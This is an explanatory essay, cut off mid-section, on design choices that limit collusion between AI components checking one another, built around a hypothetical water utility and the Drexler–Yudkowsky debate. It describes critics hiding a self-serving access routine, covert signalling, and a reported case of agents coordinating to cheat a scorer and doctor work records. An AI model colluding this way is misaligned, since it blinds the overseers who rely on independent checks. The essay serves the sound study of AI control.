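# Design choices that limit collusion between AI components, and what they cost

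## What collusion between AI components is

Many AI systems consist of several AI models, or several running instances of one model, that work on a task together. For example, one instance may draft a plan, others look for mistakes in it, and another carry it out. Each model or instance, with its defined role, is a *component*, and the whole is a *composite system*, whether or not people also take part. *Collusion* is coordination between components that serves an aim other than the system's purpose and harms that purpose. It is most serious where a designer relies on some components to check the others, because the checks still run but miss whatever the colluding components coordinate to let through.

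Composite systems are already in ordinary use. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) lists software development, negotiation and decision-making among the tasks on which AI agents now work together. These agents are built from language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text. Designers add checking components because a model writes plans and code faster than any person can review them, and a second model can read them as fast as the first writes them. A component that suggests an answer or plan is called a *proposer*, and one that looks for faults in it is called a *critic*.

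### A water utility with seven components

A hypothetical water utility uses software to control its pumps, valves and chlorine dosing. The software needs frequent changes because pumps wear out, sensors fail and demand shifts in a dry summer. The utility sets up a composite system to make these changes. One component proposes changes, and five others act as critics and review each proposal. An engineer reads the proposal and the reviews, then approves or rejects it. A seventh component installs the approved changes.

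In the starting design, all seven components are *copies*: they run on the same trained model and differ only in their instructions. They share a workspace, where each can read and write files and notes, and they keep their memory from one proposal to the next. A sensible team might well build it this way, because one model costs less to buy and maintain than several, a shared workspace removes the need to pass documents around, and components with memory don't have to relearn the plant every week.

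The five critics are there to make a missed fault unlikely. Suppose each critic overlooks a dangerous fault one time in five. If their misses are independent, all five overlook the same fault with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,125 faults. Now suppose the critics coordinate with the proposer to let a certain kind of fault through. The probability that none of them reports it is then close to 1, and adding more critics that also collude doesn't lower it. The engineer may even be worse off than with no critics, because five clean reviews are a reason to read the proposal less closely.

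### What counts as collusion

Researchers disagree about how to define collusion, mainly over whether it must be secret. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as two or more agents secretly coordinating, against the rules the designer intended, and gaining at the expense of others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) leaves secrecy out and describes collusion simply as undesired cooperative behaviour.

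In a 2026 forum discussion of the post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, one commenter holds that collusion is by dictionary definition a secret agreement. The post's author replies that friends who secretly plan a surprise party do not collude, and that people readily call something collusion even when secrecy plays little part in it. The case in point is an incident in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, largely on ways to cheat an automated test. Many of them wanted to doctor the records of their own work. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always said their aim was to trick the automated scorer, not to deceive people.

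Secrecy is therefore a poor test of collusion. "Undesired" has a different weakness, because cooperation that one party wants may be unwelcome to another. The same post gives the example of an untrusted agent that tries to break into a data centre. A monitoring model catches the agent and reports it to human auditors, so from the agent's side, the monitor and the auditors are cooperating against it. Defining collusion relative to the system's purpose solves this problem, because the monitor and the auditors were serving that purpose and the agent was not. But someone then has to state the purpose well. If the water utility tells its components only to get as many changes as possible through review, critics that approve everything are doing what the utility asked.

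Harm to the purpose can also be given a number. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing groups of language-model agents, start from a score F that the system should maximise. Let x* be the set of choices that the agents make in normal operation. Let x′ be the set that results when a group of at least two agents changes its own choices and the others keep to a fixed baseline. The group is collusive to degree Δ, for some Δ greater than zero, if

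F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ.

In words, the group's choices harm the system by at least Δ. The inequality measures only harm, so two agents that make mistakes at the same time can satisfy it without conspiring. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also use a language model to judge the agents' conversations. The two measures sometimes gave different results because agents that planned in text to collude often went on to choose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

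Collusion at the water utility might begin with the proposer submitting an update to the pump schedule that includes a routine to keep the components' own access to the control network open after the work is finished. The critics would recognise the routine and leave it out of their reviews. A critic that reported it would be a *defector*, a component that refuses to join a collusive plan or exposes it.

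Most coordination between the components is not collusion. For example, a critic finds that a proposal sets the chlorine dose by tank volume when the plant doses by flow, and it reports the error to the proposer, which corrects it. This coordination improves the utility's software.

*Correlated error* is harder to tell from collusion. It occurs when components make the same mistake because they are alike, without coordinating. All five critics might read a sensor's output as litres per minute when the sensor reports litres per second, because they all run on a model that learned to do so in training. The engineer receives the same five clean reviews as in the collusive case, but cutting the links between the critics would not help, because each makes the mistake alone. A critic built on another model might catch it.

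A single faulty component is the easiest of these cases for the design to handle. If one critic has a truncated copy of the plant manual and approves everything, the other four can still object. A lone fault in the installer is more dangerous because there is only one installer, but it still isn't collusion, since no other component is involved.

### Explicit, hidden and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when components exchange messages that set out what they will do. Human cartels do this in meetings and written agreements, and the agents on the message board did it in tens of thousands of posts. At the water utility, the proposer might leave a note in the shared workspace asking the critics to approve the pump update, and anyone who reads the workspace could find the note.

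Collusion is hidden when the components communicate but a reader of their messages cannot see that they are colluding. They may use a *covert channel*, an unintended path for passing information, or *steganography*, hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or data. For example, the proposer could order its list of changed files to signal to the critics which files to leave alone. Rose and colleagues tested hidden collusion with a blackjack game in which colluding agents count cards and signal to one another in full view. Language models that read the transcripts could not distinguish the colluding games from the honest ones unless they first saw examples of the type of signalling involved. After seeing examples of collusion from a different task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

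*Tacit collusion* needs no messages. Each component observes or predicts what the others do and adjusts to it. The standard example is pricing. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which independent programs, each learning by trial and error which prices were most profitable, settled on prices above the competitive level. The programs did not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude. The water utility's critics could do something similar, because they remember past reviews and can read one another's. If one critic stops objecting to changes that widen the components' access, the rest can notice and do the same. Copies may not even need to read one another's reviews, because each can estimate what the others will do from what it would do itself.

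The distinction matters to a designer because closing a communication channel does not stop components that collude without one. Reading transcripts may not help much either. Rose and colleagues report that in one test environment, where collusion arose without any instruction to collude, the components put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The proportion could be quite different in other environments.

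### Where the design question came from

Eric Drexler traces the idea of designing against collusion to conversations with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Drexler (2018), in the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, recalled that Minsky chaired his doctoral committee, discussed AI safety with him around 1990, and told him to write the ideas up. The idea, as Drexler (2025) described it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, was that engineers could get trustworthy answers to AI safety questions from several diverse AI systems, none of them trustworthy alone, if the systems checked one another and reliably failed to cooperate. Both accounts are Drexler's own, and he gave the earlier one about 28 years after the conversations.

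Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, remarked that people who cannot accomplish a goal safely with one AI should not imagine that they can do it with two or more. Paul Christiano disagreed in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). He pointed out that engineers already build systems from parts with different objectives, such as a self-driving car, which has separate components for vision, control and route planning. He thought collusion was probably the most principled reason to doubt this approach, and to show its force he described several ways in which two agents, each rewarded for stopping the other's thefts, might both end up stealing. But he thought that the case for unavoidable collusion rested on assumptions that nobody had spelled out. He also listed design choices that would make collusion less likely, and credited Drexler with having recently raised most of them.

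Christiano was optimistic about combining components trained on an immediate objective, but he would not combine several agents that each pursue their own long-term goal. He expected such a group to work towards some compromise among those goals.

Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, has a short section titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided". An oracle here is a system that only answers questions, and a superintelligent one answers them better than people can. The section lists five conditions that make collusion fragile. In 2022 Drexler posted a revised version to an online forum for AI safety researchers. He added a sixth condition about limiting communication, and argued there with readers who thought sufficiently capable systems would cooperate anyway. His 2025 essay reprints the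 argument as part of a broader plan for organising AI work.

Drexler claims that collusion between components fails in some practical designs, even if the components are extremely capable and none can be trusted alone. He rejects the generalisation that capable systems always collude, but he does not claim that all composite systems are free of collusion.

Examples of composite systems that collude can't refute a claim of this form, however many there are. For the same reason, the claim gives the water utility no assurance that its own seven copies won't collude. The word "practical" matters most to a designer, because nobody will build a design that prevents collusion but costs too much or does the job badly.

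The 2025 essay divides large undertakings into four tasks and assigns each to a different agent, much as a human organisation would. The utility's starting design only partly fits this scheme.

| Task | In Drexler's picture | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | AI models that compete to develop plans and critiques | One proposer without a competitor |
| Choosing | People, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems | The engineer, with advice from five copies of the proposer |
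| Executing | Specialised AI agents that compete to deliver results in small steps, on time and within budget | One installer, another copy |
| Overseeing | Specialised AI systems that monitor the work and report to people | No one |

The engineer decides whether to approve the software before it is installed, based on whichever issues the critics report. After that, no person or component checks that the software running in the plant is the version the engineer approved. This is the empty place in the last row, and it is easy to overlook because the engineer's approval feels like oversight.

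## Drexler's six conditions that make collusion fragile

Drexler argues that whether collusion succeeds depends on the conditions in which components work, and that designers control most of those conditions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that help collusion. For each, it gives an opposite condition that disrupts collusion and a matching design practice.

| What helps collusion | What makes it fragile | Design practice that Drexler pairs with it |
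|---|---|---|
| Few actors, so only a few have to join | Many actors, so many have to join | Several diverse systems compete to propose answers |
| Insensitivity to defectors: the plan works even if some refuse | Sensitivity to defectors: the plan fails unless all join | Diverse critics examine the answers, and any one of them might expose the plan |
| Similarity, such as shared histories and objectives | Diversity, such as different histories and opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different objectives that often conflict |
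| Free communication between any two actors | Communication only through limited channels | A planned network with few links between components |
| Repeated decisions, with actions that the others can observe | Single decisions, with a limited view of what the others do | Fixed models handle a series of problems without memory of earlier ones |
| Common knowledge of all these circumstances | No shared knowledge of the circumstances that matter to the plan | Each system's training covers its own task and often omits general circumstances |

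In 2019 Drexler wanted most actions to be unobservable, but the later list requires only limited observability, which is easier for a designer to provide.

### Why each condition matters

A plan that needs more participants has more ways to fail, because any of them might refuse or reveal it. At the water utility, a proposer trying to hide a routine in a pump update has to get it past five critics, whereas with one critic it would need only one accomplice.

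Sensitivity to defectors depends on how people respond to a warning. If the engineer stops a proposal whenever any critic objects, the colluders need all five critics. If the engineer follows the majority, the colluders need only three, and objections from the two honest critics don't change the result.

Components with the same training and objective tend to have the same incentives to join or oppose a plan, so if one joins, the others probably will too. If their objectives are opposed, at least one component has something to gain from exposing the plan. For example, a critic trained with a reward for every confirmed fault has an incentive to report the hidden routine, even if it would also benefit from the routine.

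Communication helps colluders coordinate the details. To help the proposer, critics have to overlook faults selectively, ignoring the access routine but still reporting the dosing error in the same proposal, or the engineer will begin to doubt them. They could agree on which fault to ignore through a note in the shared workspace. Without a communication channel, each critic would have to make the same choice independently.

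Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If each critic will stay silent only if the others do, they all have to expect one another's silence. A critic that doesn't know how many others there are, or whether one of them runs on a different model, takes a risk by staying silent, because a single report would expose the routine and make every critic that had passed it look careless or complicit.

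Repetition and observation matter because they let colluders punish a defector. A component that betrays the plan may lose the future benefits of collusion, but only if the components interact again and the others notice the betrayal.

### The repeated-game calculation

Drexler says elementary game theory inspired his list, but he gives no calculation. The theory of repeated games, which studies players who face the same choice many times, provides a calculation for the condition on repeated, observable decisions.

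Suppose a component receives a payoff of *g* in each round in which it colludes. If it betrays the others, it receives a larger payoff *d* in that round. Collusion then collapses for good, and it receives only *n* in each later round. *Repeated* punishment of this kind has a standard name in game theory, and *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a teaching text, sets it out as the "grim trigger" strategy. Let δ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the weight the component puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 10δ now. The two courses are then worth:

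Colluding: g + δg + δ²g + … = g/(1 − δ)

Betraying: d + δn + δ²n + … = d + δn/(1 − δ)

Collusion holds only if colluding is worth at least as much as betraying. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (d − g)/(d − n).

Suppose a critic at the water utility gets 10 per proposal from the collusive plan, 18 in the round when it reports the plan to the engineer, and 2 per proposal afterwards. Colluding is worth more to the critic than reporting if its discount factor δ is above (18 − 10)/(18 − 2) = 0.5. With δ = 0.6, colluding is worth 25 and reporting 21, so the critic keeps colluding. With δ = 0.4, the values are about 16.7 and 19.3, so it reports the plan.

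Now suppose the others notice a betrayal only after five rounds, and the critic gets 18 in each of them. The condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 0.5, so δ has to be at least about 0.87. For the critic with δ = 0.6, betraying is now worth about 42, compared with 25 for colluding. Hiding the components' actions from one another makes collusion harder to sustain without changing any payoff per round.

Regulators use the same mechanism in human markets. Idowu and colleagues explain that bidders in an open auction can signal to one another and immediately punish a cartel member who cheats, so competition authorities often recommend sealed bids, which let a member undercut the others before they can react. They also describe how container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements. The European Commission made the companies stop publishing these intentions, which left each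 one less certain of what the others would do.

Hiding who reported a plan may matter less than hiding whether anyone did. If the engineer rejects the pump update and removes the hidden routine, the colluders can infer that someone reported the plan. Under a grim trigger, that is enough to end the collusion, even if they never identify the defector.

In a single-move process there is no next round, so δ is zero. Betrayal yields 18 and collusion yields 10, so collusion fails. A known last round has the same effect in theory. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both players betray. They then have nothing to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires the players to know which round is last. A designer who conceals the end date from the components, in line with Drexler's advice on common knowledge, can no longer rely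 on it.

Punishment can also make collusion easier. If the colluders can push a defector's payoff down to −6 per round instead of only ending cooperation, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives temporary price wars as an example of such punishment and adds that it works only if the punishers have an interest in carrying it out. This is a reason for the water utility to stop critics from altering or burying one another's reviews.

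Ivaldi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the number of participants. In their simplest model, *N* identical firms share a collusive profit, and a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. The threshold is then 1 − 1/*N*, or 0.5 for two firms and about 0.67 for three. With a δ of 0.6, two firms can collude but three cannot, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. This argument applies to components only when they divide a gain among themselves. If the hidden routine keeps the control network open to all six components, a seventh would not reduce anyone's access, and adding it helps prevent collusion only because it might refuse to take part.

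Unequal market shares also raise the threshold. With two firms, the threshold for the firm with the smaller share *s* is 1 − *s*, which rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if its share falls from a half to a quarter. A collusive plan therefore has to satisfy the participant that gains least from it. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that market shares partly result from deeper differences between firms, such as their costs, so shares alone may not explain why a cartel is weak.

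These thresholds show only whether collusion could last once it had begun. If δ is above 0.5, two colluders would have no reason to abandon their plan. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory does not establish whether they would start colluding in the first place.

A more serious limit for AI systems is that the formula applies only to components that want different things. If copies share one aim and reporting the plan would set it back, a copy gains nothing by reporting. In that case *d* is no greater than *g*, so the threshold is zero or less and collusion holds at any δ, even in a single-move process. The formula also assumes that components compare payoffs over time, which a trained language model may not do.

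### How the conditions depend on one another

Some of the six conditions depend on others, so a designer cannot judge a system just by counting how many it meets. Having many components helps only if one defector can spoil the plan and the components are not alike. Suppose the utility adds 15 critics to its original five, but the engineer still follows the majority. Colluders then need 11 of the 20, and the other nine can object without effect. If the engineer instead acts on any objection, colluders need all 20. But if the critics are all copies, they may almost always make the same choice.

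Similarity also makes limits on memory and communication less effective. These limits hinder components with different aims, which must communicate to reach a bargain and interact again later to enforce it. Copies that share an aim may not need to do either, since each can predict the others' behavior well from its own.

The effect of group size on collusion also depends on whether the members can communicate. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, tested this with 180 people who played firms in groups of two, four or six. In each round, every firm chose how much to produce. The price fell as total output rose, so a group earned most if every firm limited its output, but each firm could gain by producing more. Half the groups could exchange typed messages in every round. Pairs colluded more easily than larger groups when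 they had no messages, but group size made no significant difference when they did.

Repeated-game theory alone does not explain this result, because its thresholds for the three group sizes (about 0.53, 0.61 and 0.67) are the same whether or not the players can talk. The experiment suggests that larger groups have trouble agreeing on a plan, and that a communication channel removes much of that trouble. The evidence is thin. Only 24 groups could talk, and only six of those had six members, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of group size. The players were also people, not AI agents. But about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board in July 2026, so their number did not prevent coordination once they had a channel.

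According to Drexler's list, common knowledge helps collusion when the components know that the other circumstances favour it. If the circumstances are unfavourable, knowing this should discourage them from colluding. Drexler uses this point in a footnote to the 2019 report. He grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligent systems would infer that others like themselves exist. But he argues that they would also infer that systems unlike themselves are acting as judges and competitors, and would recognise collusion as risky. Some of his opponents expect such systems to cooperate anyway, by predicting one another's choices.

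A designer who has met the other five conditions may therefore benefit from telling the components about them. Hiding the design is more useful when it is weak, but this works only if capable components fail to work out how weak it is.

### The water utility's starting design

The table scores the starting design against each condition, using the plan to hide an access routine in a pump update.

| Condition | What the starting design provides | Score |
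|---|---|---|
| Number of components | The proposer and all five critics would have to take part | Good on paper |
| Sensitivity to defectors | The engineer reads every review, so one objection could stop the plan | Good, if the engineer acts on a single objection |
| Diversity | All seven components are copies with different instructions | Poor |
| Limited communication | Every component can read and write in the shared workspace | Poor |
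| Single, unobserved decisions | Components remember past proposals and can read one another's reviews | Poor |
| Lack of common knowledge | The workspace and shared memory show each component who the others are and how the review works | Poor |

The number of critics and the engineer's attention to single objections both score well, but they help less than their scores suggest because both rely on at least one critic behaving differently from the rest. That is unlikely if the critics are copies with the same reasons to collude. Using a different model for even one or two critics would make both more useful. Closing the workspace while keeping seven copies would remove the easiest way for the critics to agree on a plan, but they would still be just as similar.

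The installer falls outside this scoring because it could add the routine alone, without colluding.

A poor score does not mean that the components will collude, and economists have had little success with similar lists. Fonseca and colleagues review studies of detected cartels and report no clear link between the number of firms in an industry and the frequency of cartels. They suggest that firms that can collude tacitly have less need to form a cartel, which involves meetings and the risk of fines. Authorities also detect only some cartels, so the samples may be biased. The utility therefore has reason not to treat a workspace free of suspicious notes as evidence that its design is sound, because components that can easily collude tacitly would not need to leave notes.

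### The claim that engineers would choose this anyway

Drexler claims that the design choices that help collusion are "unnecessary and often undesirable", and that the choices that disrupt it are practical and often worth making for other reasons. If he is right, developers give up little to get this protection, and teams that never think about collusion will have some of it.

Drexler gives an engineering reason for four of the six practices. Competing proposers improve the quality and reliability of answers. Critics find poor or misleading answers. A network with few links avoids unwanted dependencies between components, and fixed models without memory give stable results. He states each reason in a single clause, without measurements, but all four are familiar from other kinds of engineering. He derives a fifth practice, opposed objectives, from the first two, because a system with both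 competing proposers and critics will naturally contain conflicting objectives.

The remaining practice is to train each system on information relevant to its task, often leaving out general circumstances. Drexler calls this natural but gives no reason. His statement that the disruptive conditions are practical covers only the first five in the revised list, which excludes common knowledge, now the sixth. Common knowledge was the fifth and last condition in 2019, so he may have kept the old numbering when he added the condition on communication, or he may have meant to exclude it.

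The next section of the 2019 report makes this practice harder to defend. Drexler argues there that some tasks need broad knowledge of the world. His main example is machine translation, since translating well requires some knowledge of sport, history, human motives and technical subjects. He expects engineers to overlap the training of specialised modules wherever that improves performance, and to divide it for efficiency rather than to restrict what any module can do. A translator can know chemistry without knowing who checks its translations, but a model trained on general text may well learn about both, because people publish descriptions of how they check AI systems.

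Drexler's translation example also shows that ordinary engineering can favour one model over many. Google trained a single model to translate in both directions between 12 pairs of languages. It was no larger than a model for one pair and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Later multilingual models did better than those earlier single-pair models. Drexler cites this work to show that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, but in this case one model also replaced 12.

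The forum post *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* raises the same objection about deployed systems. It points out that all copies of ChatGPT are identical and concludes that, on this question, the picture of one unified system has so far fit better than Drexler's, though it says the trend could change. It also notes that the copies do not persist independently, which is close to the memoryless operation Drexler recommends.

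His claim is strongest for critics, because any team that cares about errors has a reason to add them. It is weaker for diversity and memoryless operation, where the water utility had ordinary engineering reasons to do the opposite. If the utility removes the components' memory, for example, someone has to supply the plant's relevant history with each proposal.

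## Whether highly capable components would cooperate anyway

Drexler's six conditions depend on components responding to the situation a designer puts them in. Yudkowsky doubts that highly capable systems would, and expects them to cooperate in almost any arrangement. A designer who agrees with him has to treat all the components as a single agent, so five reviews that find no problem are no stronger evidence than one.

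### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, made the argument in two entries. He took it further that year in the online discussion of Drexler's post. Put together, the steps are:

1. Several highly capable systems can all get a better outcome by cooperating than by working against one another.
2. Their goals don't have to be similar. Unless the goals are exact opposites, or something equally unusual, the systems have something to gain from a deal.
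3. Each system can reason about how the others reason. It may not know their exact code, but it can consider a range of possibilities and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return.
4. People cannot predict the systems this well, so they cannot take part in the deal.
5. The natural outcome for 20 such systems is therefore that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

Yudkowsky adds that people who could predict the systems well enough would not need several of them. They could bargain with one, or build one they knew would cooperate.

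His example pairs two systems with unrelated secret goals. One designs microscopic machines and wants as many staples as possible, while the other checks the designs and wants paperclips. Without needing to know what the checker wants, the designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer, both gain when a dangerous design passes.

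A simpler version needs no commitment. The designer hides the code for a new AI in its design, and a sufficiently capable checker can see that this AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Similarly, the hidden routine at the water utility keeps network access open for the critics as well as the proposer, so a critic that reads the code can see how it would benefit without trusting anyone's promise.

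Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak AI systems, produced by current training methods, might fail to cooperate. But he asked how anyone could use them to stop much stronger systems from causing a catastrophe six months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design, planning and mock attacks, and that people could use them to build defences first. Yudkowsky thought a single system confined to one technical subject would be less dangerous than several that monitor one another.

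That part of the dispute is about the fate of the world, but the utility only needs to know whether its own critics are weak in Yudkowsky's sense. He did not say how capable a system must be before his concession stops applying.

### Programs that read each other's code

Under the repeated-game calculation, collusion fails when components interact only once. Game theorists have found an exception, which is the best theoretical support for Yudkowsky's third step.

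Suppose two critics review the pump update once and never meet again. Each can stay silent about the hidden routine or report it. The table extends the earlier payoffs and lists the first critic's payoff first.

| | Second critic stays silent | Second critic reports |
|---|---|---|
| First critic stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 18 |
| First critic reports | 18, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each critic gets a higher payoff by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report and get 2, although each would get 10 if both stayed silent. This is a one-shot *prisoner's dilemma*. Most accounts of the game treat "cooperation" as the good outcome, but here it means colluding.

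Now suppose that each player submits a program to choose for them, and that each program can read the other's code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name *program equilibrium* to a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing their own. In the simplest example, both players submit a program that stays silent if the other program is identical to itself and reports otherwise, so both stay silent. A player who submits a different program gets at most 2, because the other player's program then reports.

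Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and point out that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Even a trivial edit to one copy stops the cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to the code, which doesn't change what the program does.

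Barasz and colleagues therefore studied programs that reason about each other's behaviour. Their FairBot stays silent if it can prove that the other program will too. It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, since each one's choice depends on the other's. If each tried to find out by running the other, neither would ever finish.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot stays silent and B the statement that the second does. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". The definition of FairBot gives

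□A → B and □B → A.

A proof that both stay silent also proves each statement separately, so

□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

If there is a proof that both stay silent, then both do. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The system can therefore prove A ∧ B, so both FairBots find a proof and stay silent. They settle on silence rather than reporting because each searches only for a proof of silence.

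*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation and separately considers whether either player would gain by switching programs. Neither would if the proof system is sound, because a sound system never proves that a program will stay silent when that program will report. A FairBot facing a program that reports will therefore report too.

Another approach uses simulation instead of proof. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that stays silent with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. The random chance of staying silent keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. With ε = 0.05, they need about 20 nested runs on average. A player that switches to a program that always reports gets 18 in 5% of cases and 2 in the rest. That averages 2.8, far below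 the 10 it would get by not switching.

| Program | When it stays silent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The other program is identical | Access to the code, and an exact copy |
| FairBot | It can prove that the other will stay silent with it | Access to the code, compatible proof systems, and time to find the proof |
| PrudentBot | As FairBot, and it can prove that the other would report against a program that always reports | As FairBot, with a stronger proof system for the second test |
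| Simulation program | With probability ε, or if the simulated opponent stays silent | The ability to run the other program, including the simulations inside it |

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot because FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate with anyone. PrudentBot takes advantage of those programs but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

These results show that collusion is possible in a single interaction, but not that it is inevitable. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the critics' game, these include the payoffs when both stay silent and when both report. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs relying on simulation cannot reach all of these payoffs unless they share a source of random numbers.

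In theory, if the engineer acts on any single objection, one critic that always reports is enough to expose the routine, however well the others predict one another. None of the programs in the table can be sure of gaining anything from such a critic, and the proof-based ones never stay silent when they face it.

The results of Barasz and colleagues also have gaps that matter for a real system. They prove their results for two players and leave larger groups as an open problem, noting that three agents would find it harder to agree on how to split a prize than two would to cooperate in a dilemma. They also describe a family of FairBots that wait for progressively stronger proofs. If a program of the type they study reports when facing one that always reports, it will fail to cooperate with the slower members of this family.

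### Whether trained neural networks meet the requirements

Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and add that even the finite versions of their programs might take impractically long to run.

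The theorems apply poorly to trained neural networks. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights and on its input text, and there is no known practical way to prove from these what it will do in an open-ended task. The utility's critics normally cannot read any weights, including their own. If one critic writes to another "I will stay silent if you do", the other cannot verify that it will keep this promise when the proposal arrives.

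Copies come closest to meeting the requirements. They share weights, but copies with different instructions are not identical programs in CliqueBot's sense. A copy can also predict another's reaction from its own, without reading any code.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument needs only forecasts, and a forecast doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a critic believes that the other critic will make the same choice as itself with probability *a*. Then:

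Staying silent: 10a

Reporting: 2a + 18(1 − a) = 18 − 16a

Staying silent is worth more than reporting if *a* is above 18/26, or about 0.69. When *a* is 0.9, silence is worth 9 and reporting is worth 3.6. When *a* is 0.5, the critic's own choice gives it no information about the other's, and silence is worth 5 while reporting is worth 10.

This calculation assumes that the critic treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. If the critic takes the other's choice as already settled, reporting is worth more at any level of similarity. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is correct, but a designer needs to know which one a trained model follows. A commenter in the 2022 discussion thought that copies that reasoned in the first way would have no reason to betray one another, and knew of no method for building systems that reliably reason in the second.

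Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling and that a designer must sometimes count several of them as one source of information. But he argued that copies cannot coordinate on facts only one of them has learned if they cannot communicate, and cannot time their actions together without a shared clock. These limits would not stop the utility's five critics from ignoring the access routine, because they all see the same proposal when they have to choose.

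Current language models can coordinate without meeting any of the theorems' requirements. The agents in the July 2026 incident coordinated by posting messages on a board, and components in one of Rose and colleagues' test environments colluded without being told to. A designer therefore cannot dismiss Yudkowsky's conclusion just because neural networks cannot prove theorems about each other, although neither case shows that the agents predicted one another as he describes.

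### Drexler's replies

Drexler's main reply is that his opponents need an argument that covers nearly all practical designs, because he claims only that some of them prevent collusion. He asked them for "something like a theorem" before they dismiss the approach.

Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He also granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include one that betrays the others, just as some possible superintelligence firmly believes that 222 + 222 = 555. But he was asking which systems people can actually produce with current training methods. His concession is not enough for Drexler, because a set of systems that nobody knows how to build is not a practical design.

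A commenter also complained that Drexler's standard doesn't help people decide which approaches to pursue, because they need to know how likely each is to succeed. The commenter thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler agreed that such considerations need weighing and added that composite designs can complement efforts to make each component trustworthy.

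The complaint is fair. An existence claim can give researchers a reason not to abandon a whole approach, but the utility has to judge the odds for its own design from the properties of its components and from tests.

Drexler argues that capable components would expect to face judges and competitors unlike themselves. This is a problem for a plan that relies on similarity, but it doesn't answer the example of staples and paperclips, where the checker has a different role and goal from the designer and still profits from the deal. Collusion becomes risky only if at least one component gains nothing from the plan or is too unpredictable for the others to rely on, and giving components different roles ensures neither.

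His remaining reply is that there was still no explicit argument for inevitable collusion seven years after Christiano noted the lack of one. Yudkowsky's steps are explicit enough to examine, but they rest on premises about the systems' goals, how well the systems predict one another and how they use those predictions. The theorems show that collusion can follow when such premises hold, but they don't show whether the premises hold for the systems engineers train.

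### Why closing one route may not be enough

Christiano's example in *On heterogeneous objectives* shows why someone might still expect collusion after a designer has blocked the obvious ways to collude. Two agents can each steal a cookie every day for a payoff of 1. If the other agent interferes, the interfering agent gets 1 and the thief gets −2. Each agent has a reason to stop the other, so it seems no cookies should disappear.

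But each agent could commit to interfering only if the other does. If the designer rules out commitments, the agents can reach the same result through repeated play, with each leaving the other alone as long as the other does the same. If they meet only once, they might read each other's reasoning, or use any observation of each other as a signal. Without these, they may still be able to predict each other, as the programs do. Christiano compares blocking cooperation in this way to relying on a thief who wants the cookie being unable to jump quite high enough. The approach fails if the designer misses a single route that the agents can use.

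He is not convinced, because the example assumes agents that choose whole policies for their long-term results, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such agents. The standard method, *stochastic gradient descent*, makes many small changes to a model, each of which improves its score on the examples it has just processed.

Take a critic that the utility trains to find faults. Let Bᵢ be the proposal in round *i*, fᵢ the critic at that point, and ℓ the loss, which is higher for a worse review. In simple mathematical settings, the critic's total loss over many rounds satisfies

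Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R

for any fixed alternative critic f′, where R grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In words, training does almost as well as the best fixed critic would have done on the same proposals.

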